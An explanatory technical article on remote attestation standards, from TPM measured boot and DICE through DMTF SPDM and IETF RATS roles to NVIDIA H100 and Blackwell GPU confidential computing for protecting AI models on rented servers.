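# Trusted Computing Group attestation standards and GPU confidential computing for AI workloads

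## How a security chip reports what a computer has booted (1999 to 2018)

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party which firmware and software it has started. The computer sends cryptographic fingerprints of the code, signed with a key that its hardware protects, and the other party compares them with the fingerprints of approved code. The computer industry first standardised remote attestation for PCs, using a small security chip on the motherboard. Standards bodies and chipmakers later extended it to virtual machines in data centres and to the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. Some proposals for governing AI now rely on it to check how people use those processors.

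The procedure needs hardware because software alone cannot reliably report whether a computer has been tampered with. Suppose a bank's server asks a laptop whether anyone has altered its operating system. The answer has to come from a program on the laptop. An attacker who has replaced part of the operating system can also replace that program, or feed it clean copies of the files it inspects, so the bank receives the same reply as before. Adding a second program to check the first doesn't help, since the attacker can alter both. For devices that handle money or control machinery, asking "without requesting proof, just isn't good enough", in the words of the Trusted Computing Group's *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024).

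The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) is the industry standards body that specifies the chip. It took over from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, which Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft announced in October 1999. The alliance released its first specifications in early 2001, but two years later only IBM had brought out products that supported them, according to Tech Monitor. Intel, AMD, Microsoft, IBM and HP founded the TCG in April 2003. *Trusted Computing Group Forms* (Fisher, 2003) reported that the new body planned to adopt the alliance's specifications and had invited all 200 alliance members to join. According to the TCG's own chronology, a range of business PCs with the chip began shipping in 2004. Version 2.0 of the chip's specification, with a wider choice of cryptographic algorithms, followed in 2014 and became an international standard in 2015.

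### Hashing each stage before it runs

The chip is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small processor with its own memory. The rest of the computer can reach it only through a fixed set of commands. Some manufacturers build the same functions into the main processor, but the separate chip is easier to follow.

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The TCG uses "measurement" to mean a hash of firmware, software or settings, taken before the computer uses them.

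In a measured boot, as Osborn and Challener (2013) describe it, each piece of code from power-on measures the next piece, passes the measurement to the TPM and only then runs that piece. The TPM keeps the results in Platform Configuration Registers, of which a PC's chip has 24. No command lets software write a chosen value into a boot register. Software can only "extend" the register, and the TPM then computes

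new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means joining two numbers end to end. A register that starts at zero and receives the measurements m1, m2 and m3 therefore ends at H(H(H(0 || m1) || m2) || m3), a single number that depends on all three measurements and on their order.

Real hashes are too long to follow by eye, so this example uses a toy hash. It joins the old value and the measurement, each written as two digits, into one number, divides that number by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware measures as 17, the boot loader as 42 and the operating system's kernel as 88. An attacker then alters the boot loader slightly, so that it measures as 43.

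| Stage | Measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement with altered loader | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Boot loader | 42 | 93 | 43 | 94 |
| Kernel | 88 | 76 | 88 | 79 |

The kernel is the same in both cases, but the final value has changed from 76 to 79. Once the altered boot loader is running, it can send the TPM any number in place of the kernel's measurement. With the toy hash, it can hide the change by sending 85, which brings the register back to 76. With SHA-256, the attacker would need about 2^256 attempts to find such a number. Restarting the computer clears the register, but the firmware then measures the altered loader again before running it.

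The whole process depends on the first code to run. No earlier code can measure it, so everyone who relies on the result has to assume that it works correctly. Such a component is called a root of trust, which the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) describes as an element that "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". The TPM supplies two roots of trust, one for storing measurements and one for reporting them. The root of trust for measurement is outside the chip, in the computer's start-up code. Many processors have to load microcode and start their memory controller before they can hash anything, and the Trusted Computing Group counts all of that as part of the root. It sets no standard for what the root may contain, because this differs between processors.

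### From a hash to a judgement

The bank can't trust a register value that the laptop's software sends over the network unsigned. The TPM therefore holds an attestation key, a private key that never leaves the chip in readable form. Anyone can check its signatures with the matching public key. The party checking the result, called the verifier, sends the computer a fresh random number, or nonce. The TPM signs the nonce together with a digest of the registers. The signed package is called a quote, and it is the TPM's form of what attestation standards generally call evidence. Without the nonce, an attacker could save a quote from a clean boot and replay it after infecting the machine.

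Software can ask the TPM to sign ordinary data with the attestation key, so an attacker might try to forge a quote by having the chip sign data that looks exactly like one. To prevent this, the specification requires every message that the TPM itself generates to begin with a fixed value, and the TPM will not use the attestation key to sign outside data that begins with the same value. The verifier has to check that the value is there.

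Anyone can generate a key pair in software, so a signature proves little until the verifier has some reason to believe that the key is inside a real TPM. Certificates, which are signed statements about public keys, provide that reason. The chain of certificates starts with the chip's manufacturer, who can certify an endorsement key unique to each TPM. Because websites could have used this unique key to track a person from site to site, the TCG allowed it to decrypt messages but not sign quotes, and had owners create separate attestation keys for signing.

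The Trusted Computing Group sets out how a new attestation key then earns its own certificate:

1. The owner sends a certificate authority the new public key along with the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key.
2. The authority encrypts a secret challenge so that only the holder of the endorsement key can read it, and ties the challenge to the identity of the new attestation key.
3. The TPM decrypts the challenge, and releases it only if that same attestation key is present in the chip.
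4. The authority sees the right answer, concludes that one genuine TPM holds both keys, and signs a certificate for the attestation key.

Routers and industrial controllers don't raise privacy concerns for individuals, so their makers can skip the exchange and ship each device with a certified attestation key already installed.

A TPM accepts whatever measurements it receives, so a valid quote by itself shows only that some genuine TPM received these numbers. An attacker could get such a quote by sending a clean machine's measurements to a TPM wired to something else. To guard against this, the computer's maker issues another certificate, the platform certificate, in which it vouches that this TPM is connected to this machine's measuring code. That connection is then the weak point, and the Trusted Computing Group notes that attackers have more opportunity to probe it when the TPM is a separate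 chip than when it is built into the processor.

The verifier can now trust the signed value, but a number such as 79 doesn't show whether the computer loaded a virus or last week's security patch. The verifier therefore also asks for the event log, the computer's list of every measurement, with hints such as "GRUB version 2.06" (GRUB is a common boot loader). The log sits in unprotected memory, but the verifier can detect changes to the measurements by repeating the extend calculation over them and comparing the result with the value the TPM signed. It then looks up each entry among the reference values, which are the measurements that approved software versions should give and which their makers publish in signed files. A relying party, which acts on the verifier's verdict, can then admit the laptop to a network or turn it away. The Internet Engineering Task Force later gave these roles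 standard definitions.

Much of the practical work is maintaining the lists of reference values. Every firmware update adds entries, and an unlisted hash could be malware or a release that nobody has catalogued yet. The specification also offers a second method, recording who signed the code and judging it by the signer. This requires a much shorter list, but trusted vendors also ship code with security holes, and a verifier that checks only signers will accept the faulty release as well as the repaired one. According to the specification, verifiers will therefore often need both methods.

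### DICE: keys that depend on the code

A TPM costs money and uses board space and power that a sensor or disk controller may not have to spare. In September 2017 the Trusted Computing Group announced a design for such devices, the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), and in March 2018 it published *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine*. DICE makes the device's keys depend on the code that the device runs, without using registers or a separate chip.

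The manufacturer gives each chip a random number of its own, the Unique Device Secret (UDS), for example by burning it into fuses. At every reset a small piece of trusted hardware or read-only code reads the secret, hashes the first code due to run, and combines the two into a new secret, the Compound Device Identifier (CDI). The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a revision of the same document, gives two acceptable formulas:

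CDI = H(UDS || H(first code))

CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(first code))

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret key, here the UDS. Either formula is acceptable for compatibility, but HMAC protects the UDS better, providing roughly twice the bits of security with the same hash algorithm. The hardware then blocks all access to the UDS until the next reset and passes the CDI to the code it has just measured.

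Later boot stages repeat the step with the previous CDI in place of the UDS. Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, which fills in details that the TCG leaves open, computes each one as

next CDI = KDF(current CDI, H(next code and its settings))

where KDF is a key derivation function, a standard way of making new secret keys from an old one. A further derivation turns each CDI into a private key and its public partner. Every stage has to destroy or lock away its own CDI before the next one starts.

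If malware replaces the first code, the hash changes, and so do the CDI and every key derived from it. The malware cannot compute the old keys because that requires the UDS, which the hardware locked before the malware ran. A legitimate security patch also changes the keys, so the patched device can no longer derive the ones it used to encrypt its data. Google's profile avoids this problem with a second CDI for encryption, computed only from inputs that stay the same after an update, such as the identity of the code's signer.

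A verifier can accept a key it has never seen if a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer. The manufacturer certifies a public key derived from the UDS. During each boot, the matching private key signs a certificate that contains the first code's new key and the code's measurement, and each stage does the same for the next. Malware also receives a valid certificate, but with its own hash in it. The verifier follows the chain back to the manufacturer, compares each measurement with its reference value, and sends a nonce for the last stage to sign.

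DICE needs less hardware than a TPM but relies more on firmware. A TPM keeps its attestation key away from the computer's software, whereas each DICE stage handles its own secrets. If approved first code has a bug that leaks its CDI, an attacker can impersonate that device until an update changes the measurement. The manufacturer may also be able to update the engine that does the first hashing, but the CDI normally stays the same because it does not include a measurement of that engine.

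### Recording code and refusing code

Measured boot records altered code but does not stop it from running. In secure boot, also called verified boot, each stage checks the digital signature on the next against an approved public key and does not run code that fails the check. The manufacturer has often fixed a hash of this key permanently in the chip.

Many machines use both secure boot and measured boot, which catch different problems. An old release with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so secure boot lets it run unless the maker has revoked it, while measured boot shows exactly which release ran. Measured boot provides no protection until something checks the record and acts on it. The TPM can do this itself through what the TCG calls sealing, in which the chip releases a secret such as a disk-encryption key only when chosen registers hold expected values. An altered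 boot loader may therefore start normally but be unable to read the disk.

### What the motherboard's chip leaves out

The TPM stores and reports measurements, but the boot software makes them, as *Looking Forward*, from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, also describes. If the boot software doesn't measure something, no quote will cover it. A nonce proves that the TPM has just signed the quote, but the measurements may date from a boot three months earlier, and an attacker could have broken into a running program since then without changing any register. Linux can measure files as programs open them, which narrows this gap but makes the log to check far longer.

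The TPM also does not hide a computer's working data from the people who run the computer. It protects its own keys and can withhold a sealed secret, but once software has decrypted something into main memory, an operator with sufficient access can read it there. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002) presents the chip as a significant step towards a secure computing environment, which it does not create by itself. That exposure of data in memory hardly matters on an office laptop, because the owner and the operator have the same interests, but if a company sends a secret AI model to a rented server, the server's operator may be able to copy the model even when the company can use a quote to check which system software the server booted.

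The motherboard's TPM cannot inspect the firmware inside a GPU. A modern server's disk controllers, network cards and graphics accelerators contain computers of their own, each running its own firmware. These parts often come from different suppliers and have their own roots of trust, so the Trusted Computing Group cautions against treating "the platform" as a single thing with a single root of trust. The TPM may hold a measurement of the GPU's driver, which runs on the main processor, but evidence about the GPU's firmware has to come from the GPU, signed with its own key. NVIDIA later built such keys into its data-centre chips.

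## Shared standards for attesting devices and protected virtual machines (from 2019)

A TPM cannot stop a rented server's operator from copying a customer's secret AI model out of memory, so chipmakers built that protection into the main processor. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. Intel's SGX, released in 2015, protected part of a single program, and developers usually had to adapt their software to use it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. Customers can usually run existing programs unchanged in such a confidential virtual machine.

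On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the program that divides the machine among customers) can read every virtual machine's memory. With a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts that memory under a key the hypervisor can't obtain and prevents the hypervisor from changing the contents undetected. The hypervisor still decides when each virtual machine runs, so the operator can shut one down at any time. Data that the virtual machine writes to a disk or sends over a network leaves the protected area, so the virtual machine's software has to encrypt it.

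### Attesting one virtual machine

A TPM's quote describes the whole server, including the operator's firmware and hypervisor. The customer of a confidential virtual machine mainly needs evidence about that virtual machine and the processor that protects it. The processor's security firmware therefore measures the virtual machine's initial memory contents as the hypervisor loads them.

The customer also has to know that a secret will reach the virtual machine that produced the evidence. Both Intel's and AMD's evidence formats leave 64 bytes for the virtual machine to fill, and a company can use them to deliver its model safely:

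1. Software inside the virtual machine creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
2. The virtual machine hashes the public key together with the company's nonce and puts the result in the 64 bytes. The processor's security hardware and firmware sign it along with the launch measurement.
3. The company checks the signature, the measurement and the hash.
4. The company encrypts the model's decryption key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.

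Without the hash, the operator could forward evidence from a genuine virtual machine, attach its own public key and receive the model's key.

The launch measurement covers only what the hypervisor loaded at the start. Intel's TDX adds four registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend later, as with a TPM's registers. The customer no longer has to trust the hypervisor, but still depends on the chipmaker's hardware, firmware and signing keys.

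### The Confidential Computing Consortium

Each chipmaker designed its own TEE and evidence format. In August 2019 the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, announced the Confidential Computing Consortium to bring together the companies involved. Its founding premier members were Alibaba, Arm, Google Cloud, Huawei, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat, and AMD and NVIDIA joined later. The members include cloud companies that the technology is supposed to prevent from accessing their customers' data.

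The Consortium defines confidential computing as the protection of data in use by computing on it in a hardware-based, attested TEE. "In use" distinguishes this from the older practice of encrypting data on a disk or a network. The Consortium added "attested" to its original definition later. The addition matters because a customer who can't check the evidence has to trust the operator's claim that a TEE exists.

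The Consortium publishes definitions and hosts open-source projects, but it doesn't write the protocols. Those and the data formats come mainly from DMTF, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Trusted Computing Group. One of the Consortium's projects, Veraison, which began at Arm, provides components for building a verifier that can handle evidence from several chipmakers.

### SPDM: checking a device before using it

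The processor's protection doesn't extend to a GPU, disk controller or network card plugged into the server. Before a confidential virtual machine sends such a device any secrets, it needs to check that the device is genuine and which firmware the device runs. DMTF, an industry body that writes standards for managing computers, published the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for this purpose in December 2019.

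An SPDM exchange has a requester, which starts the conversation, and a responder, which answers. The requester is usually software on the host or a server's management controller, and the responder is usually the device. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) sets out this order:

1. **Version.** The requester sends GET_VERSION, and the device lists the SPDM versions it supports.
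2. **Capabilities.** With GET_CAPABILITIES the requester learns which optional functions the device has, such as reporting measurements or opening encrypted sessions.
3. **Algorithms.** The requester offers a list of hash, signature and encryption algorithms in NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, and the device selects from it.
4. **Certificates.** GET_DIGESTS fetches hashes of the device's certificate chains. If the requester doesn't already have a matching copy, it fetches the full chain with GET_CERTIFICATE and checks that it leads to a manufacturer it trusts.
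5. **Challenge.** The requester sends a nonce in CHALLENGE, and the device signs its reply with the private key that matches its certificate.
6. **Measurements.** GET_MEASUREMENTS returns hashes of the device's firmware and settings, or in some cases the raw data.
7. **Key exchange.** KEY_EXCHANGE and FINISH give both sides the same secret keys, with which they encrypt and authenticate what follows.

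The first three steps are unprotected, so an attacker on the connection could delete the strong algorithms from the requester's list to make the device pick a weak one. The device's signature in the challenge step also covers the earlier messages, so the signature check fails if the two sides saw different lists.

Devices that use SPDM don't have to support the challenge, measurements or key exchange, and those that provide measurements don't have to sign them. Unsigned measurements outside an authenticated session are no more trustworthy than the laptop's own report about its operating system. A buyer therefore needs to know which of these functions a product supports, as well as whether it supports SPDM.

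A toy version of the key exchange, with the public numbers 23 and 5, shows how two parties can agree on a secret over a line that others can read. The requester picks a secret number, 3, and sends the remainder when 5^3 is divided by 23, which is 10. The device picks 7 and sends the remainder of 5^7, which is 17. The requester then computes the remainder of 17^3, the device computes the remainder of 10^7, and both get 14, their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 10 and 17 but has to work out one of the secret numbers to reach 14. That is easy with numbers this small, but no ordinary computer can do it at the sizes SPDM uses. The device also signs the exchange, because otherwise an attacker in the middle could agree on one key with each side and read all their messages.

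SPDM 1.1 added encrypted sessions in August 2020. Version 1.0 let a requester identify a device and read its measurements, but not protect the data it sent afterwards. DMTF's reference implementation, *libspdm*, now supports both the requester and responder roles, and developers can build it into NVIDIA's open-source Linux driver.

### Who checks the evidence, and who acts on it

SPDM can deliver measurements to the host, but somebody still has to decide whether they are acceptable. The IETF, which standardises many internet protocols, set out common terms for that work in RFC 9334. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, assign the participants roles, shown here for the company with the secret model:

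| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence | The confidential virtual machine and its processor |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | A checking service |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The company's server that holds the model's key |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The processor's maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The maker of the virtual machine's software |

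RFC 9334 is an informational document and doesn't specify messages that two products could exchange. It separates two decisions that people easily confuse. The verifier applies one policy to the evidence and might report that the evidence is genuine and that the machine runs firmware from last March. The relying party then applies its own policy to that result. A hospital might refuse to send patient records to a machine with firmware that old, while a game company might accept it.

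One organisation can take several roles. If a chipmaker endorses its own devices, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier, a relying party depends on that company for the entire attestation result. The relying party can require the verifier to attest its own software first, which guards against malware in the verifier but not against a dishonest chipmaker.

The results can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport pattern, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and can show it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check pattern, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result.

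The passport suits a machine that connects to many services, since each service only needs to understand the result and the verifier doesn't have to be available every time. But a machine can change after it receives a passport, so the result needs a time limit or other proof that it is recent. A background check happens when the relying party needs the answer, but it fails if the verifier is offline, and it may give the relying party details about the machine that the owner would rather keep private. A company that runs its own verifier on the same server as the relying party needs no protocol between them.

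A server with several GPUs contains many attesters. Birkholz and colleagues call such a machine a composite device and give the example of a large network router, in which a main module, the lead attester, collects evidence from the modules in the other slots and passes it all to the verifier. The lead attester also reports how the parts fit together, which matters because separate evidence from a genuine virtual machine and a genuine GPU doesn't show that the two are connected.

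### A common token, and schemes that don't fit

The IETF published the Entity Attestation Token, a format for the contents of attestation messages, as RFC 9711 in April 2025. The token is a signed list of named statements, or claims, such as the device's model, the nonce, whether debugging is switched on, and the software's measurements. It builds on web token formats that many programs can already read. A device can use a token to send evidence, and a verifier can use one to return its result, so a recipient has to check who signed it and for what purpose. Products may include different claims, so the relying party's policy has to specify which ones it needs.

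RFC 9334 is intended to be neutral between processor designs, but some attestation schemes don't fit it well. In *SoK*, a poster on attestation in confidential computing, Sardar, Fossati and Frost argue that it cannot express Intel's attestation because it leaves local attestation out of scope. On Intel processors, a protected program or virtual machine first produces a report that only other protected software on the same machine can check. A protected program called the quoting enclave checks this report and signs evidence that outsiders can verify. RFC 9334 can describe the signed evidence, but it expressly excludes the methods by which parts of one machine pass messages to each other. This exclusion matters for security analysis because a fault in the local step could lead the quoting enclave to sign false evidence.

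The other gap Sardar and colleagues identified is anonymous attestation. Intel's EPID scheme, for example, let a verifier confirm that a signature came from a genuine Intel chip without learning which one. They also found the text ambiguous in places, such as on the difference between a role and the entity that performs it, and submitted corrections to the IETF.

The IETF working group has partly addressed anonymity in a draft on Direct Anonymous Attestation, the family of methods that includes EPID. The draft adds an issuer to the roles. Another draft in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* extends RFC 9334 with more detail on endorsements and reference values. The anonymity problem has become less pressing for Intel's processors because Intel closed its service for checking EPID signatures in 2025. Both SGX and TDX still include local attestation.

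### The Trusted Computing Group adopts the shared standards

The newer standards borrowed a good deal from the Trusted Computing Group. SPDM lets a device's permanent key sign certificates for keys that change with the firmware, as in DICE. SPDM 1.3, released in June 2023, added a log of extended measurements much like the TPM's event log.

Trusted Computing Group's *TCG DICE Concise Evidence Binding for SPDM* (2024), written with DMTF's SPDM committee, specifies how a DICE device can send its evidence in SPDM messages. SPDM already carried the certificates that DICE creates at each boot, but the accompanying measurements could be in a different format. The binding defines a manifest, a structured list that describes the measurements in a format compatible with manufacturers' reference-value files. If the manifest only points to values elsewhere in the SPDM reply, a lead attester combines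 the two before the verifier compares them with the reference values. SPDM doesn't require this manifest, so a verifier may still encounter devices that use another format.

Henk Birkholz and Ned Smith, who co-wrote RFC 9334, contributed to the binding, as did Thomas Fossati, who co-wrote the criticism.

In December 2025 the Trusted Computing Group applied SPDM to the TPM. Commands to a separate TPM chip travel along wires on the motherboard, where an attacker with physical access might read a disk key as the chip releases it or change a measurement on its way to the chip. Under the new specification, the host acts as requester and the TPM as responder, and they send ordinary TPM commands through an encrypted SPDM session. The TPM needs to support only the parts of SPDM used for this. The specification sets no requirements for the host, so the computer's maker has to ensure that the start-up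 code recognises the right TPM. If that code accepted any key, an attacker on the wires could open a session with each side.

The Trusted Computing Group also began to describe attestation as a whole in its Attestation Framework, Part 1 of which came out in November 2025. *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) is a draft for public comment, dated March 31, and tells readers not to design products from it yet. It uses the IETF's roles and covers composite devices, verifiers that run as a service and confidential virtual machines. A signature cannot reveal that a manufacturer installed the wrong key, and the draft states that some of the trust has to come from outside the computer, through design reviews, factory audits and physical security.

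### Preparing for quantum computers

Most existing attestation signatures use RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker with a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate a device's private key from its public key and sign false evidence. The risk to the key exchange is more immediate because an eavesdropper can record an encrypted session today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, so a model sent to a GPU could leak years later. An attacker can't forge a signature on a fresh nonce this way until the computer exists, but manufacturers build some signing keys into chips that stay in service for many years.

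SPDM was the first of these standards to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms. Version 1.4, published in May 2025, was the first version to support them for both signatures and key exchange, according to *Post-quantum security in platform management* by PQShield, which sells such cryptography. It supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange. In ML-KEM, one side sends a public key and the other uses it to return a secret in protected form. But according to DMTF, the older version 1.3.1 became the international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, in March 2026. A product can therefore follow the international standard without supporting any quantum-resistant algorithms.

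The TPM followed in 2026, when version 1.85 of its specification added ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Milburn's *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (2026). A chip could support one of these algorithms and still lack other functions that quantum-resistant attestation needs, so in August the Trusted Computing Group defined a "PQC-ready" TPM as one that meets version 1.07 of its profile for PCs, and a "PQC-upgradable" TPM as one that an update can bring to that level. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) reported that certification for these chips was only planned. Until certification starts, buyers have to judge the vendor's evidence themselves.

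The software company wolfSSL demonstrated an Infineon TPM that creates ML-DSA signatures on the chip, and its software also supports the SPDM connection to the TPM (Ishikiriyama, 2026, *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The demonstration included reading all 24 registers and fetching the chip's endorsement certificates, but the published list of tests doesn't include a quote signed with ML-DSA. Even with such a quote, a verifier would need quantum-resistant signatures on every certificate up to the manufacturer's, because an attacker who can forge any of those signatures can vouch for a fake TPM.

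## NVIDIA GPUs that attest themselves, from the H100 to Blackwell (2023 to 2026)

A company that sends its secret AI model to a confidential virtual machine still has to move the model onto a GPU to run it at a useful speed. On an ordinary server the operator could read the model there, because the hypervisor has full access to the GPU's memory. The company therefore needs a GPU that blocks the operator's access. The GPU also has to supply its own evidence, because neither the motherboard's TPM nor the processor's evidence covers the GPU's firmware.

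NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation data-centre chip, was the first GPU to offer both confidential computing and attestation. NVIDIA gave selected customers early access to the confidential-computing mode in July 2023 and later made it generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software for running programs on GPUs. NVIDIA says Hopper was also the first generation with measured boot and a root of trust on the chip.

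In this mode the H100 blocks the host from accessing most of its memory. Its computing cores work only inside this protected region, and the units that copy data in and out encrypt whatever leaves. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory either, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. The NVIDIA driver in the virtual machine encrypts the model and writes it to the buffer, and the GPU copies it into the protected region and decrypts it there. The operator can read the buffer but sees only encrypted data.

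The H100 can't provide this protection alone. The driver holds the keys for the encrypted traffic, and the model passes through the virtual machine's memory on its way to the GPU. In an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could read both. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) therefore requires a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, preferably the newer SEV-SNP. Even after start-up, anyone who breaks into the virtual machine can also undermine the GPU's protection.

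### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the company rents one H100 with a confidential virtual machine. The table lists the steps that lead to the release of the model's key, along with the RATS role involved in each step and the body whose standard NVIDIA uses.

| Step | RATS role | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The GPU starts signed firmware and measures it | Attester | NVIDIA's own design |
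| 2. The driver and the GPU open an encrypted session | Attester (virtual machine and GPU) | DMTF: SPDM |
| 3. The verifier checks five certificates and whether NVIDIA has revoked any | Verifier, with NVIDIA as endorser | IETF: Online Certificate Status Protocol |
| 4. The GPU sends a signed report of 64 records | Attester | DMTF: SPDM |
| 5. The verifier compares the records with reference values | Verifier, with NVIDIA as reference value provider | Trusted Computing Group: reference-file format |
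| 6. The verifier issues its result | Verifier | IETF: Entity Attestation Token |
| 7. Software in the virtual machine sets the GPU ready | Relying party | NVIDIA's own design |
| 8. The company's server releases the model's key | Relying party | The company's own policy |

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses RATS terms for the two roles NVIDIA has with its networking products. NVIDIA has the same two roles with its GPUs.

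The operator writes the chosen mode to a memory chip on the GPU board and resets the GPU. Firmware then erases the GPU's memory, sets up its firewalls and opens the connection to the host. The attestation report records the mode, so the operator can't pass off an unprotected GPU as a protected one.

Several small processors inside the GPU start one after another. On boards with an external root-of-trust chip, that chip checks the first processor's firmware, and the GPU's own read-only code checks it again, according to an answer in *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. Another of these processors, the GPU System Processor, manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. The driver supplies this processor's firmware at start-up, and the GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it.

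The driver now opens an SPDM session as the requester, with the GPU System Processor as the responder. Both derive 44 keys from their shared secret, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 32 belong to the H100's eight copy engines, which move data between the GPU and the bounce buffers. Each engine has one pair of keys for applications and another for the operating system, with a separate key for each direction. The other 12 protect commands, error reports and similar traffic.

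The verifier in this example is a program inside the virtual machine. It collects five certificates:

- The GPU supplies the attestation certificate, which contains the public half of the attestation key, and the device identity certificate, for a key that NVIDIA burned into that one chip.
- The driver supplies the certificates for NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root.

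A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate and other certificates that match it, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

The verifier next requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), the things hashed include settings fixed at the factory, firmware stored on the board, firmware that the driver loads, and the state of the firewalls and debugging connections. The report also gives the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The verifier uses these version numbers to fetch two signed files of reference values from NVIDIA, then compares the values with the records.

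NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists further checks, such as whether the report contains the verifier's nonce. The checks produce a token with one overall verdict and a separate claim for each one, so a relying party can reject a GPU with debugging enabled even if everything else passes.

A mismatch can result from a legitimate repair rather than an attack. NVIDIA introduced a repair for some Hopper GPUs that permanently disables faulty memory channels and changes the chip's measurements. NVIDIA warned that repaired GPUs could fail attestation with drivers older than version 550.127.05, which didn't recognise the change as legitimate. GPU verifiers therefore have the same problem with outdated reference values as TPM verifiers.

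If the checks pass, software in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready to accept work. The virtual machine then asks the company's server for the model's decryption key. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* provides for such a server, a key broker that the virtual machine contacts over the network. The broker shouldn't rely on the GPU's attestation result alone, because that result doesn't cover the virtual machine.

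### How closely NVIDIA follows the Trusted Computing Group

The H100's attestation key depends on the GPU's firmware, much as a DICE key does. The GPU derives the key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of particular firmware, then signs the key's certificate with its permanent identity key. The verifier checks that the firmware hash in this certificate matches the one in the attestation report.

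NVIDIA (2026) states that the certificate chains of its external root-of-trust chips comply with DICE, and NVIDIA describes its BlueField-3 network device as following a Trusted Computing Group draft for DICE-style attestation. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur and the list of verifier checks make no such claim for the GPU. In the forum thread about the root of trust, a developer who knew the DICE specification asked which component signs the report. The replies explained the boot order and the signing but didn't mention conformity to DICE. On this evidence, the GPU's design resembles DICE, but a buyer shouldn't assume that it meets specific requirements, such as the Trusted Computing Group's rule that hardware must block access to the device secret until the next reset.

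NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* specifies the Trusted Computing Group's format for all Hopper and Blackwell driver and VBIOS reference files, which list SHA-384 hashes by record number. The guide's example file refers to version 1.01 of the format's specification, the *TCG Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Information Model*. NVIDIA's public service can also supply files in CoRIM, a newer format from the IETF, according to the IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*.

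### Who enforces the ready state

Accounts of the ready state conflict. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that CUDA programs may run only after attestation succeeds. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the GPU as withholding its session keys until then. But in NVIDIA's sequence, the driver and GPU agree on their keys one step before attestation. Gu and colleagues write that the user can choose to set the ready state after seeing the attestation result, and Google Cloud tells customers to set it with an administrator's command after every reboot.

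Most of these accounts are consistent with each other if the GPU's ready state works as a switch controlled by software in the virtual machine. NVIDIA's programming reference defines the state as whether the GPU is accepting work. None of the accounts describes the GPU checking the verifier's result, so an administrator could presumably turn the switch on without running a verifier.

The company therefore can't assume that a working GPU has been attested. It can check the GPU's evidence before releasing the key, or require a virtual machine that always runs the check. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* takes the second approach, with software in the virtual machine that runs NVIDIA's verifier before any application container starts. If the processor's measurements cover that software, the company can confirm remotely that the check was in place.

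### Checking the processor and GPU together

The GPU's evidence doesn't cover the driver that holds the keys. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer loaded a modified driver and found that the GPU still passed attestation. According to the reply, the "driver" reference values describe firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU. The driver itself runs on the CPU, so the CPU's evidence has to cover it. Otherwise, an operator could supply a virtual machine with an altered driver that passes every GPU check and then copies the session keys.

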